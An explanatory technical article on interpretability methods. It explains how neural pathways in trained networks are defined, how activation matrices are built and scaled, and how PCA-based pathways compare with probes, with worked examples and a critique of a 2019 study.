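# How neural pathways are defined and extracted from a trained network

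## What a neural pathway is

A neural pathway is a group of units inside a trained neural network that an analyst treats as one working part. A network that labels sentences or images may contain thousands of units, and training sets the connections between them without recording what each unit does. The analyst has a list of properties that people can recognise in the inputs, such as whether a sentence contains a negation, and wants to know which parts of the network track each one.

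Comparing 5,000 units with 30 properties takes 150,000 comparisons, and most single units contribute very little to the network's answer. Sorting the units into 40 groups first reduces the number of comparisons to 1,200. But researchers use several rules for sorting units, and two rules can give different pathways for the same network.

### Units, activations and attributes

A network computes its answer in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights that are fixed once training ends, adds up the products and passes on a new list. A unit is any element of this calculation whose value a researcher records. The simplest unit is a neuron, which produces one number in the list. A unit can also be the output of an attention head (a part of a language model that moves information between words) or a feature that a separate tool has learned to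 read out of the network. A unit's activation is its value on a given input, so unlike the weights, it changes from input to input.

An attribute is a human-readable property that the analyst records for each input, often as 1 for present and 0 for absent.

Take an imagined network of six units that reads a sentence and produces one number. In its first layer, units A and B each take the value 1 if the sentence contains a negation, C takes the value 1 if the sentence is a question, and D takes the value 1 if it contains a semicolon. In the second layer, E adds twice the value of A to the value of C, and F multiplies D by ten. The output is E plus F. Unit B has no outgoing connection at all. Four test sentences, none of them with a semicolon, give these activations:

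| Sentence | A | B | C | D | E | F | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Negated statement | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Negated question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The six columns of unit values form an activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit.

The correlation coefficient measures how closely two such columns rise and fall together. For columns *a* and *b* with averages *ā* and *b̄*, it is

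r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)² ).

The correlation r runs from −1 (one column falls in exact proportion as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1. For A and E, the top of the fraction is 2 and the bottom is √(1 × 5), so r is 0.89. For C and E, it is 0.45. The same formula can compare a unit with an attribute. The negation attribute has the values 0, 0, 1, 1 on the four sentences, so its correlation with E is also 0.89. For D and F, r is undefined because neither ever changes, which makes the bottom of the fraction zero.

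A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict an attribute from a network's activations. *Deep Neural Model Inspection and Comparison via Functional Neuron Pathways* (Fiacco, Choudhary and Rosé, 2019) uses logistic regression, which gives every unit a weight, adds up the weighted activations and turns the sum into a probability. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes probes as detecting correlations rather than causes. In the six-unit network, a negation probe could put all its weight on B and never make a mistake, even though B cannot affect the output.

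### Why single units are poor objects of study

Labeling units one at a time, without grouping them, sometimes works. *Mechanistic?* (2024) lists several early studies of language networks that tied individual neurons to sentiment, syntax or bias, many of which checked the link by intervening on the network. But most neurons can't be labeled this simply. If they could, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) observes, describing every neuron and its connections would be enough to fully account for a network.

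Usually, though, the relation between units and functions is many-to-many. Hinton (1986) had already described a form of representation in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. In the six-unit network, for example, unit E responds to both negations and questions, and units A, B and E all carry information about negation.

Researchers call a unit like E polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a strict definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and changing those activations alters the model's behaviour for both concepts. E meets both conditions. Unit B would not be polysemantic even if it responded to a dozen concepts, because changing its activation does not alter the model's behaviour. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022)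 shows examples of polysemantic neurons in both an image classifier, InceptionV1, and a language model, GPT2-Medium.

According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), features share neurons mainly because the network has more features to represent than it has neurons. The survey also lists other causes, including attributes that tend to occur together in natural data and an incidental kind of sharing that appears even when neurons are plentiful.

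Sharing can also arise because the network stores a feature as a combination of units. Suppose that one unit's activation is *n + q* and another's is *n − q*, where *n* marks a negation and *q* a question. Both units respond to both features, even though there are as many units as features. An analyst who looked at either unit alone would see a mixture, but half the sum of the two activations recovers *n* exactly, and half the difference recovers *q*.

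The larger parts built into the network's design do not solve the problem. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are also polysemantic, that whole layers are too coarse to be natural parts, and that some representations in language models may span several layers. The analyst therefore needs a rule for drawing the group boundaries.

### Four definitions in use

One way to define a pathway is to group units that vary together over many inputs. Fiacco and colleagues define pathways as sets of co-firing neurons that cut across layers, and extract them by factoring the activation matrix. In a network that tags names in text, they found a group that was typically active on capitalised words and also on "van" and "de", the lowercase parts of some surnames. Some of its units came from the part of the network that processes characters and others from the part that processes whole sentences.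 In the six-unit network, grouping every pair with a correlation above 0.8 gives A, B and E.

Other researchers want to explain a single answer. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues use "pathway" for a union of paths that connect the input to the output, and select it by measuring how much each unit contributes to the response to one input. For one photograph of figs, they might keep only the 2% of neurons that contribute most to the label "fig". On the plain question in the table, the output is 1. Setting either C or E to zero reduces it to 0, and setting any other unit to zero doesn't change it, so the pathway for that question is C and E.

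Another rule is to choose a behaviour and find the parts whose removal changes it. Such a group is usually called a circuit, which *Mechanistic?* describes as a sub-network that closely reproduces the full model's performance on a narrow task. If zeroing six attention heads made a language model stop matching verbs to plural subjects, those heads would be candidates for the circuit. In the six-unit network, suppose the behaviour is giving negated sentences a higher output. The average output is 2.5 with a negation and 0.5 without, a gap of 2. Zeroing C lowers both averages by 0.5, which leaves the gap unchanged. Zeroing either A or E closes the gap, so the pathway consists of A and E.

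The last rule needs no inputs. It groups units connected by strong weights, so a block of units counts as one part if they are densely connected to each other and sparsely connected to the rest of the network. In the six-unit network, the connection from D to F has a weight of 10, and no other weight exceeds 2. A cutoff of 5 therefore selects D and F, even though both units stayed at zero on every test sentence.

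No two of these groups match, and the group from the weights shares no unit with the other three. None of the rules is wrong, because each measures something different about the network. The correlation between "the pathway" and negation would therefore depend on which group the analyst used.

The six-unit network was designed to make the definitions disagree, so it matters whether they also disagree in trained networks. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) tested part of this question in *Clustering units in neural networks*. They trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, discarded the 21 that fell below 80% accuracy, and grouped the units in each hidden layer (a layer between input and output) by eight measures of similarity. Four measures compare how two units respond to inputs, for example by the covariance of their activations. The other four compare how the two units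 affect the output or the training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Groupings agreed well among the input-based measures and usually well among the output-based ones, but the input-based groupings agreed little with the output-based ones. Lange and colleagues had expected all eight measures to give broadly consistent results.

Lange and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 untrained networks with random weights. The mismatch appeared there too, and training narrowed it slightly, so the networks had not learned it. These were very small networks on an easy task, and Lange and colleagues concede that digit recognition may have no meaningful modular solution, but they still expect the mismatch to hold more widely. The result is enough to show that an analyst cannot assume that grouping units by how they vary together gives the same groups as grouping them by how they affect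 the output. The experiment did not include groups drawn from the weights, but Lange and colleagues cite work by Béna and Goodman in which even extremely sparse connections between modules did not always give the modules separate functions.

### Active together, or passing signals

The word "pathway" suggests both that certain units are active together and that signals pass between them, and these claims need separate evidence. Fiacco and colleagues describe their pathways as neurons that fire together and also as neurons that work together while the model makes predictions, but factoring an activation matrix measures only whether neurons fire together.

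Units A and B have a correlation of 1.0, the highest possible, because both read the same input, but no connection links them. Lange and colleagues found that near-copies also arise in real training when dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, pushes sets of units towards behaving like replicas of one another. Units D and F have a strong connection, but it carried nothing on any of the four sentences. Fiacco and colleagues also distinguish connection from use. They argue that co-activation appears only when the network runs, so dividing up the graph of weights cannot by itself reveal a pathway in their sense.

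The ambiguity predates artificial networks. Fiacco and colleagues say they were inspired by neuroscience, and they cite a study of the rat brain by Sharpe, Sokoloff and colleagues (1975), *Mapping of Functional Neural Pathways by Autoradiographic Survey of Local Metabolic Rate*, the first report of functional brain imaging based on local glucose use. The method uses a radioactive tracer similar to glucose. *Visualizing Neural Pathways Affected by Alcohol in Animals* explains that neurons use about 80% of their energy to transmit signals and get nearly all of it from glucose, so active regions absorb more of the tracer, which then stays trapped in the cells. Brain slices taken afterwards show which regions were active, mainly during the first 10 to 15 minutes, but they don't trace a signal from one region to the next.

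Neuroscientists have since given the two claims separate names. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) defines functional connectivity as statistical dependence between two neural systems, whatever its cause. Effective connectivity is the influence that one system exerts over another. *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity* adds the third standard sense, structural connectivity, which is the physical wiring. The wiring limits which influences are possible but does not determine which occur. *Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models* makes this point about the brain, and D and F are a small example of it.

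Functional links also tend to outnumber effective ones. If one node drives a second and the second drives a third, all three become statistically dependent, including the pair with no direct link. *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI* describes this as filling in a sparse pattern. The gap grows quickly as the chain gets longer. A chain of ten units has 9 connections but 45 pairs, and every pair may be correlated.

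In a brain, researchers generally have to infer effective connectivity by fitting a model to recordings, and until recently the nematode *C. elegans* was the only adult organism with a complete wiring diagram. In an artificial network, they can read every weight and overwrite any activation, so they can test directly whether a signal passes from one unit to another. On the negated statement, setting A to zero lowers E from 2 to 0 and leaves B at 1. A signal therefore passes from A to E but not from A to B, even though B is the unit that correlates perfectly with A.

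## Which units and inputs go into the activation matrix

An analyst must build the activation matrix, with M rows for the inputs and N columns for the units, before grouping units by how they vary together. The analyst chooses which parts of the network to record, at which point in each text, on which inputs and on what scale. The grouping method uses only this matrix, so it can't find a pathway through units that the analyst left out.

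### Units

The columns can cover whichever units the analyst chooses. Fiacco and colleagues recorded units from several layers in the networks that tag names. In two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, they recorded only the representations just before the final classification. They therefore could not have found pathways running from early layers to late ones in those two networks, even if such pathways existed.

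Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and each layer adds its results to the list instead of replacing it. If *h*ₗ is the list after layer *l*, then

*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *F*ₗ(*h*ₗ₋₁),

where *F*ₗ is the calculation inside the layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads add information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block computes a set of neurons and adds weighted sums of them. The analyst can record the stream, the heads' outputs, the neurons, or features learned from any of these.

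A single coordinate of the stream (one number in the list) need not stand for anything. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) bases this argument on the fact that layers read from the stream and write to it through weighted sums. Suppose the stream holds two numbers, 3 and −1, and the next layer uses their sum, 2. The network could instead store the sum and the difference, 2 and 4, and the next layer could get the same 2 by using only the first number. If all the other weights changed to match, the network would give the same output on every input, but both columns of the activation matrix would change, and their correlations with an attribute might change too.

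There is more reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful than stream coordinates, because a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. ReLU, a common nonlinearity, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns 3 and −1 into 3 and 0, and a next layer that adds them gets 3. If the network stored the sum and difference of the original numbers instead, 2 and 4, ReLU would leave both unchanged and the next layer would get a sum of 2. An analyst therefore can't swap one set of neurons for another without changing what the network computes. A neuron can still be polysemantic. The numbers in an attention head's output are more like stream coordinates, since no nonlinearity acts on them one by one before the network combines them. *Residual Streams* points out that the blocks in some image models apply ReLU immediately before adding to the stream, which gives the stream's coordinates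 a special status in those models.

Stream coordinates in trained transformers are less arbitrary than the argument implies. Elhage and colleagues examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached absolute values above 6, which is extreme for this model. If the coordinates were arbitrary, large features should spread across all of them. Elhage and colleagues then trained two more models with random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed about as well as the original without extreme values in their streams, so transformers don't need special coordinates to work.

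Elhage and colleagues suspected, but did not prove, that some coordinates have unusually large values because of Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each weight. In a follow-up on a model with 12 million parameters, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that these large values disappeared when a simpler algorithm, SGD, replaced Adam. This result supports the suspicion, though it comes from one very small model. A coordinate's unusually large values may therefore be a by-product of training.

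The analyst also has to decide how to combine layers. GPT-2, an early transformer, has 12 layers of 768 stream coordinates. Placing the layers side by side gives 9,216 columns and lets a pathway include units from several layers. But the stream is a running total, so a value that layer 2 adds can show up again in every later layer. Eleven columns might therefore be perfectly correlated only because they contain copies of the same value.

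Stacking the layers instead keeps 768 columns and produces twelve times as many rows. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) does this, treating the stream after each part of a layer as a separate sample. Stacking helps show how the stream changes with depth, but each column then spans all the layers, so the matrix can't show a pathway that links units in different layers.

### Positions

A text of 20 tokens gives 20 lists of activations at each layer, so the analyst has to decide what one row of the matrix represents.

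In models that process text from left to right, each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so only the final token can reflect the whole text. A row taken there represents the text just before the model predicts what comes next. Other networks have a special classification token. In *Towards Extracting and Understanding the Implicit Rubrics*, Fiacco, Adamson and Rosé (2023) recorded activations at this token in transformers that grade student essays, so each row represented one essay.

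Recording every token gives many more rows. With M texts of L tokens each, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) obtains M × L activation vectors at each point in the stream. Each row represents one token in its context, which suits attributes of words, such as capitalisation, better than attributes of whole texts, such as authorship. A thousand essays of 20 tokens each give 20,000 rows but only a thousand independent observations of authorship, so a significance test that treats the rows as independent will overstate the evidence.

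Averaging over tokens brings the matrix back to one row per text, but it makes the values depend on the text's length. Suppose a unit has the value 1 on the word "not" and 0 on every other token. Its average is 0.2 in a five-token sentence and 0.05 in a twenty-token sentence, even though both contain one "not".

The choice of activations can make a large difference even within one network. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared representations of ten unrelated sentences in Mamba, a language model that carries a running state forward instead of using attention. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The final states had an average similarity of 0.9999, while the averages over tokens had a similarity of 0.453. The final states may still contain information about the sentences, because subtracting the large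 part common to all ten leaves the small differences between them.

### Inputs

The sample needs inputs with and without each attribute, or the attribute will have no correlations, as with semicolons in the six-unit network. The proportions also affect each unit's variance. If a unit has the value 1 on names and 0 on other words, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of names. The variance is 0.0475 at 5% names and 0.25 at 50%, more than five times as large, so methods based on variance will give the unit more weight in the second case. Fiacco and colleagues balanced the classes in their name-tagging sample. Balancing makes rare attributes easier to find, but the share of variance that a pathway accounts for then describes the balanced sample and not ordinary text.

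Balancing the essays on some properties can also leave others correlated. Fiacco and colleagues sampled their training essays to even out scores, lengths and school districts. But in the essays they analyzed, some writing prompts came only from certain schools. Some groups of units correlated with school demographics, and Fiacco and colleagues concluded that many of these groups were probably responding to the essay topic.

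The number of inputs limits how many components any factoring of the matrix can produce. Most such methods start by centring, which means subtracting each column's average from every value in it. Each column then sums to zero, so the last row is always minus the sum of the other rows and adds nothing new. In symbols,

number of components ≤ min(M − 1, N).

Although the network has six units, the four sentences given to it allow at most three components. They produce only two, because every column is a combination of "negated" and "question". In the essay study, the analysis sets ranged from 72 to 407 essays, so the maximum number of components ranged from 71 to 406, despite thousands of activations. The smaller sets did yield fewer components.

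A related problem affects probes. If M − 1 components are present, a linear regression on all the units can fit any attribute exactly on those M inputs, even one assigned at random. Only a test on new inputs can show whether the fit reflects a real relationship between the units and the attribute.

### Scaling

Centring changes where each column's values lie but not how widely they spread. Standardising also divides by the column's standard deviation, σ, which measures the spread:

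*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ,

where *x* is an activation and μ is the column's average. Every standardised column has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

The total variance of a matrix is the sum of its columns' variances. If 999 columns have a standard deviation of 1 and one column has a standard deviation of 100, that one column contributes 10,000 of the total variance of 10,999, or 91%. Standardising the columns reduces its share to 0.1%, the same as every other column's.

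Standardising also has drawbacks. A unit that varies between 0 and 0.001 counts as much as one that varies between 0 and 10, and the analyst has to drop constant columns because their standard deviation is zero. In the residual stream, the result also depends on which coordinates the network uses, because standardising rescales each one separately. Fiacco and colleagues do not report standardising. They used the default settings of scikit-learn, a software library whose principal component routine centres the columns but does not rescale them. Standardising can change which correlations with attributes appear, as a worked example will illustrate later.

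### A few very large coordinates

The imagined column with a standard deviation of 100 is plausible in transformers. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied four language models and found that one to five "rogue dimensions" often dominated comparisons between tokens. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for 99.6% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. In the final layer, the leading coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

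Centring removes a coordinate's average of 180 but leaves its variance. Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three coordinates still dominated the comparisons after centring in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Standardising worked better, bringing similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity in all four models except in the early layers of BERT.

Some of the largest values occur at only a few tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a value of 2,622 in a layer of LLaMA2-7B where the median size was 0.2. They call a value a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in two fixed coordinates, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break, and they barely change from one text to another. The outlier features described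 in earlier work are instead large at many tokens. Sun and colleagues found no overlap between the coordinates of massive activations and those of outlier features in the two models they checked.

A value that hardly depends on the text can still dominate the variance if the matrix includes every token. Take texts of 128 tokens and a stream of 4,096 coordinates. Suppose one coordinate is 2,600 at the starting token and 0 everywhere else. Its variance is

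2,600² × (1/128) × (127/128) ≈ 52,400.

If the other 4,095 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 0.5, their variances add up to about 1,024. The remaining coordinate then accounts for 98% of the total variance, but it only indicates which token came first. Recording activations only at the final token would avoid this problem. Averaging over tokens would make the coordinate a measure of text length, because the starting token would add 260 to the average for a ten-token text but only 26 for a hundred-token text.

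Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a general version of this for uncentred matrices. Let *c* be the squared length of the starting token's activation vector divided by the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Let α measure how closely the others align with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then a single direction accounts for at least (*c* + α)/(*c* + 1) of the matrix's sum of squares. If the starting token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 2,000 others, *c* is 500 and the share is at least 99.8%, even if α is zero.

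Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect after centring. For each model, they recorded every token at a middle layer and calculated how much of the variance lay along the single direction in which the rows vary most:

| Model | Share of variance along one direction |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% |
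| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% |

In the first four models, keeping enough components to cover 95% of the variance would mean keeping only one. The share also varies by layer. In a separate experiment on Pythia-1.4B, it was 93–94% at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the final layer. This fits what Sun and colleagues saw in LLaMA2-7B, where the massive values appear at layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces these values to a few early feed-forward blocks and finds that the additive stream then carries them forward.

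Leaving out the first token is a simple remedy that doesn't always work. Delisle and Tan found that it cut the share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. They also removed the dominant direction. If *v* is a unit vector in that direction and *x* is a centred row, the new row is *x* − (*v*·*x*)*v*, where *v*·*x* is the amount of *x* that lies along *v*. Unlike standardising, this leaves the rest of the matrix on its original scale.

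Whether the large coordinates matter to the network is a separate question from whether they should shape the pathways. Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant coordinates to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet and found almost no change in the predictions. But in LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that setting four massive activations to zero at layer 2 cut average accuracy on a set of tasks from 69% to 37%. Replacing them with their average values did no harm, which suggests that the network relies on them as constants rather than as information about the text. The studies changed activations in different models at different depths, so their results don't contradict each other.

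Other large coordinates carry information about the inputs. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) tested how well single coordinates could do a task alone and found that accuracy rose strongly with variance. On one task, using only BERT's fifth-largest outlier dimension lowered performance by 0.56%, while using only the largest lowered it by 22.26%. Discarding every high-variance coordinate could therefore remove the ones that track the attribute. It is safer to check whether a large coordinate varies with the content of the inputs or only with token position, and to extract the pathways both with and without it.

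## Pathways as principal components

Fiacco and colleagues extract pathways from the activation matrix with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for replacing many columns of numbers with a few. Each pathway is a component, which consists of N weights, called loadings, one per unit. The component's score on an input measures how active the pathway is on that input. The score is the sum of the input's activations, each multiplied by its unit's loading.

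A pathway defined as a principal component has no clear boundary, because every unit has a loading in every component and one unit can have large loadings in several. A unit with a negative loading tends to become less active as the component's score rises, so "co-firing" describes only units whose loadings have the same sign.

### Loadings and scores from the covariance matrix

Let X be the centred activation matrix. Its covariance matrix is

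S = XᵀX / (M − 1).

S has one row and one column per unit. The entry for two units measures how much they vary together, and the diagonal holds each unit's variance.

The scores for a set of loadings *w* are *t* = X*w*, and their variance is *w*ᵀS*w*. PCA finds the loadings that make this variance as large as possible. Doubling every loading would quadruple the variance without changing the pathway, so the squared loadings must add up to 1. *Statistical hypothesis testing of factor loading in principal component analysis* turns this into the equation

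S*w* = λ*w*.

A vector that satisfies the equation is an eigenvector of S, and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by *w*ᵀ gives *w*ᵀS*w* = λ, so the eigenvalue equals the variance of the scores. The first component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Each later component is the direction of largest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones, and its scores are uncorrelated with theirs. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the units, so dividing a component's eigenvalue by that total gives the share of variance it explains.

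For the six-unit network and its four sentences, only two eigenvalues are above zero, 2.28 and 0.39:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 85% |
| Component 2 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 15% |

Unit A has a variance of 1/3 and covariances of 1/3 with B, 2/3 with E and zero with C. For component 1, A's entry in S*w* is therefore (0.35 + 0.35 + 2 × 0.85)/3, or about 0.80, which matches 2.28 × 0.35. The component's scores on the four sentences are −1.71, −0.71, 0.71 and 1.71. They correlate at 0.92 with negation and 0.38 with being a question. Unit B has the same loading as A, although it has no outgoing connection.

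The sign of a component is arbitrary. If *w* solves the equation, so does −*w*, with the same variance and the sign of every score reversed. A pathway that is "active on negations" in one run of the software may be "active on sentences without negations" in another. *Seven confluence principles*, a statistical comparison of methods for assigning charges to atoms, explains that when two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of the two eigenvectors is an equally good solution. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the inputs can rotate the components by a large angle.

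Publications also differ in what they call a loading. Some multiply each eigenvector by √λ, and *On the analysis of clonogenic survival data* notes that on standardised data this turns the loadings into correlations between units and scores. This scaling does not change the order of the units within a component. On unstandardised data, getting correlations also requires dividing by each unit's standard deviation, which can change the order.

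The analyst then decides how many components to keep. A common rule is to keep the largest ones until they explain a chosen share of the variance, which scikit-learn's *PCA* routine accepts as a setting. In the six-unit network, a 75% cut-off would keep only component 1 and discard component 2, whose scores have a correlation of 0.92 with whether the input is a question.

### The 2019 study

Fiacco and colleagues applied the method to four networks. Two perform textual entailment, which means they classify whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One of these is a BiLSTM encoder, which processes each sentence word by word in both directions. The other is a decomposable attention model, which matches words between the sentences, compares the matches and adds up the results. The remaining two tag names in text and differ only in how they process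 the letters of a word. One uses a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters along the letters, and the other uses a BiLSTM.

They kept enough components to explain about 75% of the variance in each network, a cut-off they call arbitrary. F1 in this table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, multiplied by 100:

| Network | F1 on its task | Pathways kept | Variance explained |
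|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72.8 | 15 | 76.9% |
| BiLSTM encoder | 57.4 | 175 | 76.5% |
| Name tagger, CNN letters | 94.4 | 40 | 74.5% |
| Name tagger, BiLSTM letters | 83.7 | 35 | 75.1% |

They then matched the pathways in two ways. In one, they correlated each pathway's scores with a quantity of interest. For entailment, this was the class of each sentence pair. For name tagging, it was 1 if the two taggers disagreed on a word and 0 if they agreed.

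The other match linked pathways to attributes. For each attribute, they trained a logistic regression probe on all the recorded units, which gave one weight per unit. They compared these weights with each pathway's loadings using Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the values. They argued that if a pathway and a probe respond to the same thing, units with high weights in the probe should also have high loadings in the pathway.

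In the decomposable attention model, three pathways had scores that correlated above 0.25 with the class. In the BiLSTM encoder, 14 pathways correlated with it, none above 0.2. Fiacco and colleagues concluded that individual pathways were more informative in the attention model. But they report the 14 at a significance level of 0.05. If that was the threshold, about 9 of 175 unrelated pathways would pass it by chance. The correlation also depends on how the analyst numbers the three classes. If contradiction is 0, neutral is 1 and entailment is 2, a pathway active only on neutral pairs has a correlation of zero in a balanced sample.

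The entailment attributes came from a stress test whose items fall into nine categories, each meant to require a particular kind of reasoning or to contain a particular distraction. The table gives the F1 of the probe for each category, now on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rank correlation of the best-matching pathway:

| Category | Attention: F1 | Attention: ρ | BiLSTM: F1 | BiLSTM: ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
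| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Length difference | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| Negation | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Numbers | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Word overlap | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Content-word swap | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Function-word swap | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Keyboard swap | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Spelling swap | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.09 |

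The probes often did well, but no pathway matched any of them closely. The highest rank correlation between a pathway and a probe, for any category in either model, was 0.29. The antonym probe in the attention model reached an F1 of 0.93, but its correlation with the best-matching pathway was only 0.19. The negation probe classified perfectly, but its highest correlation with any pathway was 0.08.

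Fiacco and colleagues take this gap to mean that the networks contain the information, but probably as a by-product of some other learned function. They suggest that the models may be "cheating" by using a shortcut unrelated to the intended reasoning. If many models did the same, the dataset might be to blame for not requiring that reasoning.

The name taggers gave similar results. Probes predicted 13 of 50 word features almost perfectly, but the rank correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.23. The pathways that best explained disagreements between the taggers mostly accounted for a lot of variance, while those that best matched word features mostly accounted for little. Fiacco and colleagues inferred that both taggers had learned the word features and that other functions caused the disagreements.

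Their most concrete finding was a high-variance pathway in the CNN tagger for capitalised words and for "van" and "de", which had no equivalent in the other tagger. They concluded that the network had memorised "van" and "de" as exceptions to the rule that names start with a capital. A simpler explanation may be that the pathway's sentence-level units respond to a word's position inside a name. Testing the pathway on "de" in a French phrase that isn't a name, or on a rarer surname particle such as "ter", would help distinguish between the two explanations.

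The rank correlations seem to have missed this pathway. Fiacco and colleagues number the CNN tagger's pathways from 0 to 39 in order of decreasing variance. The best match was number 35 for "contains a capital", number 30 for words in title case, and number 38 for words entirely in capitals, so none was a high-variance pathway. The problem may therefore be the comparison between loadings and probe weights rather than the pathways.

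### When loadings match probe weights

Consider a probe fitted by ordinary least squares. If *c* lists the covariance of each unit with the attribute, the probe's weights are

*b* = S⁻¹*c*.

If the attribute is exactly the score of component *k*, then *c* = S*w*ₖ, so *b* = S⁻¹S*w*ₖ = *w*ₖ. The weights equal the loadings and ρ is 1, which is the case that supports the method.

Few attributes will equal a single component's score. Let *r*ₖ be the correlation between the attribute and the scores of component *k*. Since the components are at right angles to each other, *c* is proportional to the sum of *r*ₖ√λₖ *w*ₖ over all components. Applying S⁻¹ divides each term by λₖ, which gives

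*b* ∝ Σ (*r*ₖ/√λₖ) *w*ₖ.

The probe's weights are therefore biased towards components with small variance. Suppose an attribute has a correlation of 0.8 with a component of variance 100 and 0.2 with a component of variance 1. The two terms are 0.8/10 = 0.08 and 0.2/1 = 0.2, so the cosine similarity between the probe's weights and the loadings is 0.37 for the large component and 0.93 for the small one. An analyst who chose the component with the highest cosine similarity would pick the pathway that is less correlated with the attribute.

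This may be why several of the matches in the CNN tagger came so late in the list. Of the 24 word features with a reported match, 10 matched one of the last ten pathways kept. The components removed by the 75% cut-off may include closer matches, because the probes could use every recorded unit, including the remaining 25% of the variance. In the attention model, the antonym pathway was number 12 in a list numbered from 0 to 14, so a somewhat lower cut-off would have removed it.

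However, the probes were fitted with scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, not ordinary least squares. Fiacco and colleagues report using default settings unless they say otherwise, and by default *LogisticRegression* penalises large weights (regularisation). Mueller (2019), replying in a mailing-list thread titled *LogisticRegression*, describes the option to switch the penalty off as a recent addition to the library.

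The effect of a penalty is easiest to see in least squares. Adding a penalty of α times the sum of squared weights changes the size of each term from *r*ₖ/√λₖ to *r*ₖ√λₖ/(λₖ + α). When the attribute equals one component's score, the penalty shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so their ranks still match the loadings perfectly. When the attribute mixes components, the penalty changes the mixture. For the example above:

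| Penalty α | Similarity to the component with r = 0.8 | Similarity to the component with r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

Here a stronger penalty helps, because the attribute mainly follows the large component. If the two correlations were swapped, the small component would be the right one, and raising α from 0 to 100 would reduce the probe's similarity to it from almost 1 to 0.62. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights can distort the result even in the single-component case, because it sets some weights to exactly zero.

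Units that carry the same information cause a further difficulty. In the six-unit network, many probes detect negation without error. Each of these three has a different rank correlation with component 1, whose scores have a correlation of 0.92 with negation:

| Probe for negation | ρ with the loadings of component 1 |
|---|---|
| B alone | 0.27 |
| Half of E minus half of C | 0.52 |
| A quarter of A + B + E − C | 0.76 |

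So ρ can be low even when the probe is perfect and a pathway tracks the attribute closely. The antonym result of 0.19 doesn't establish whether the network has a pathway for antonyms.

### Why a probe's weights are not a map

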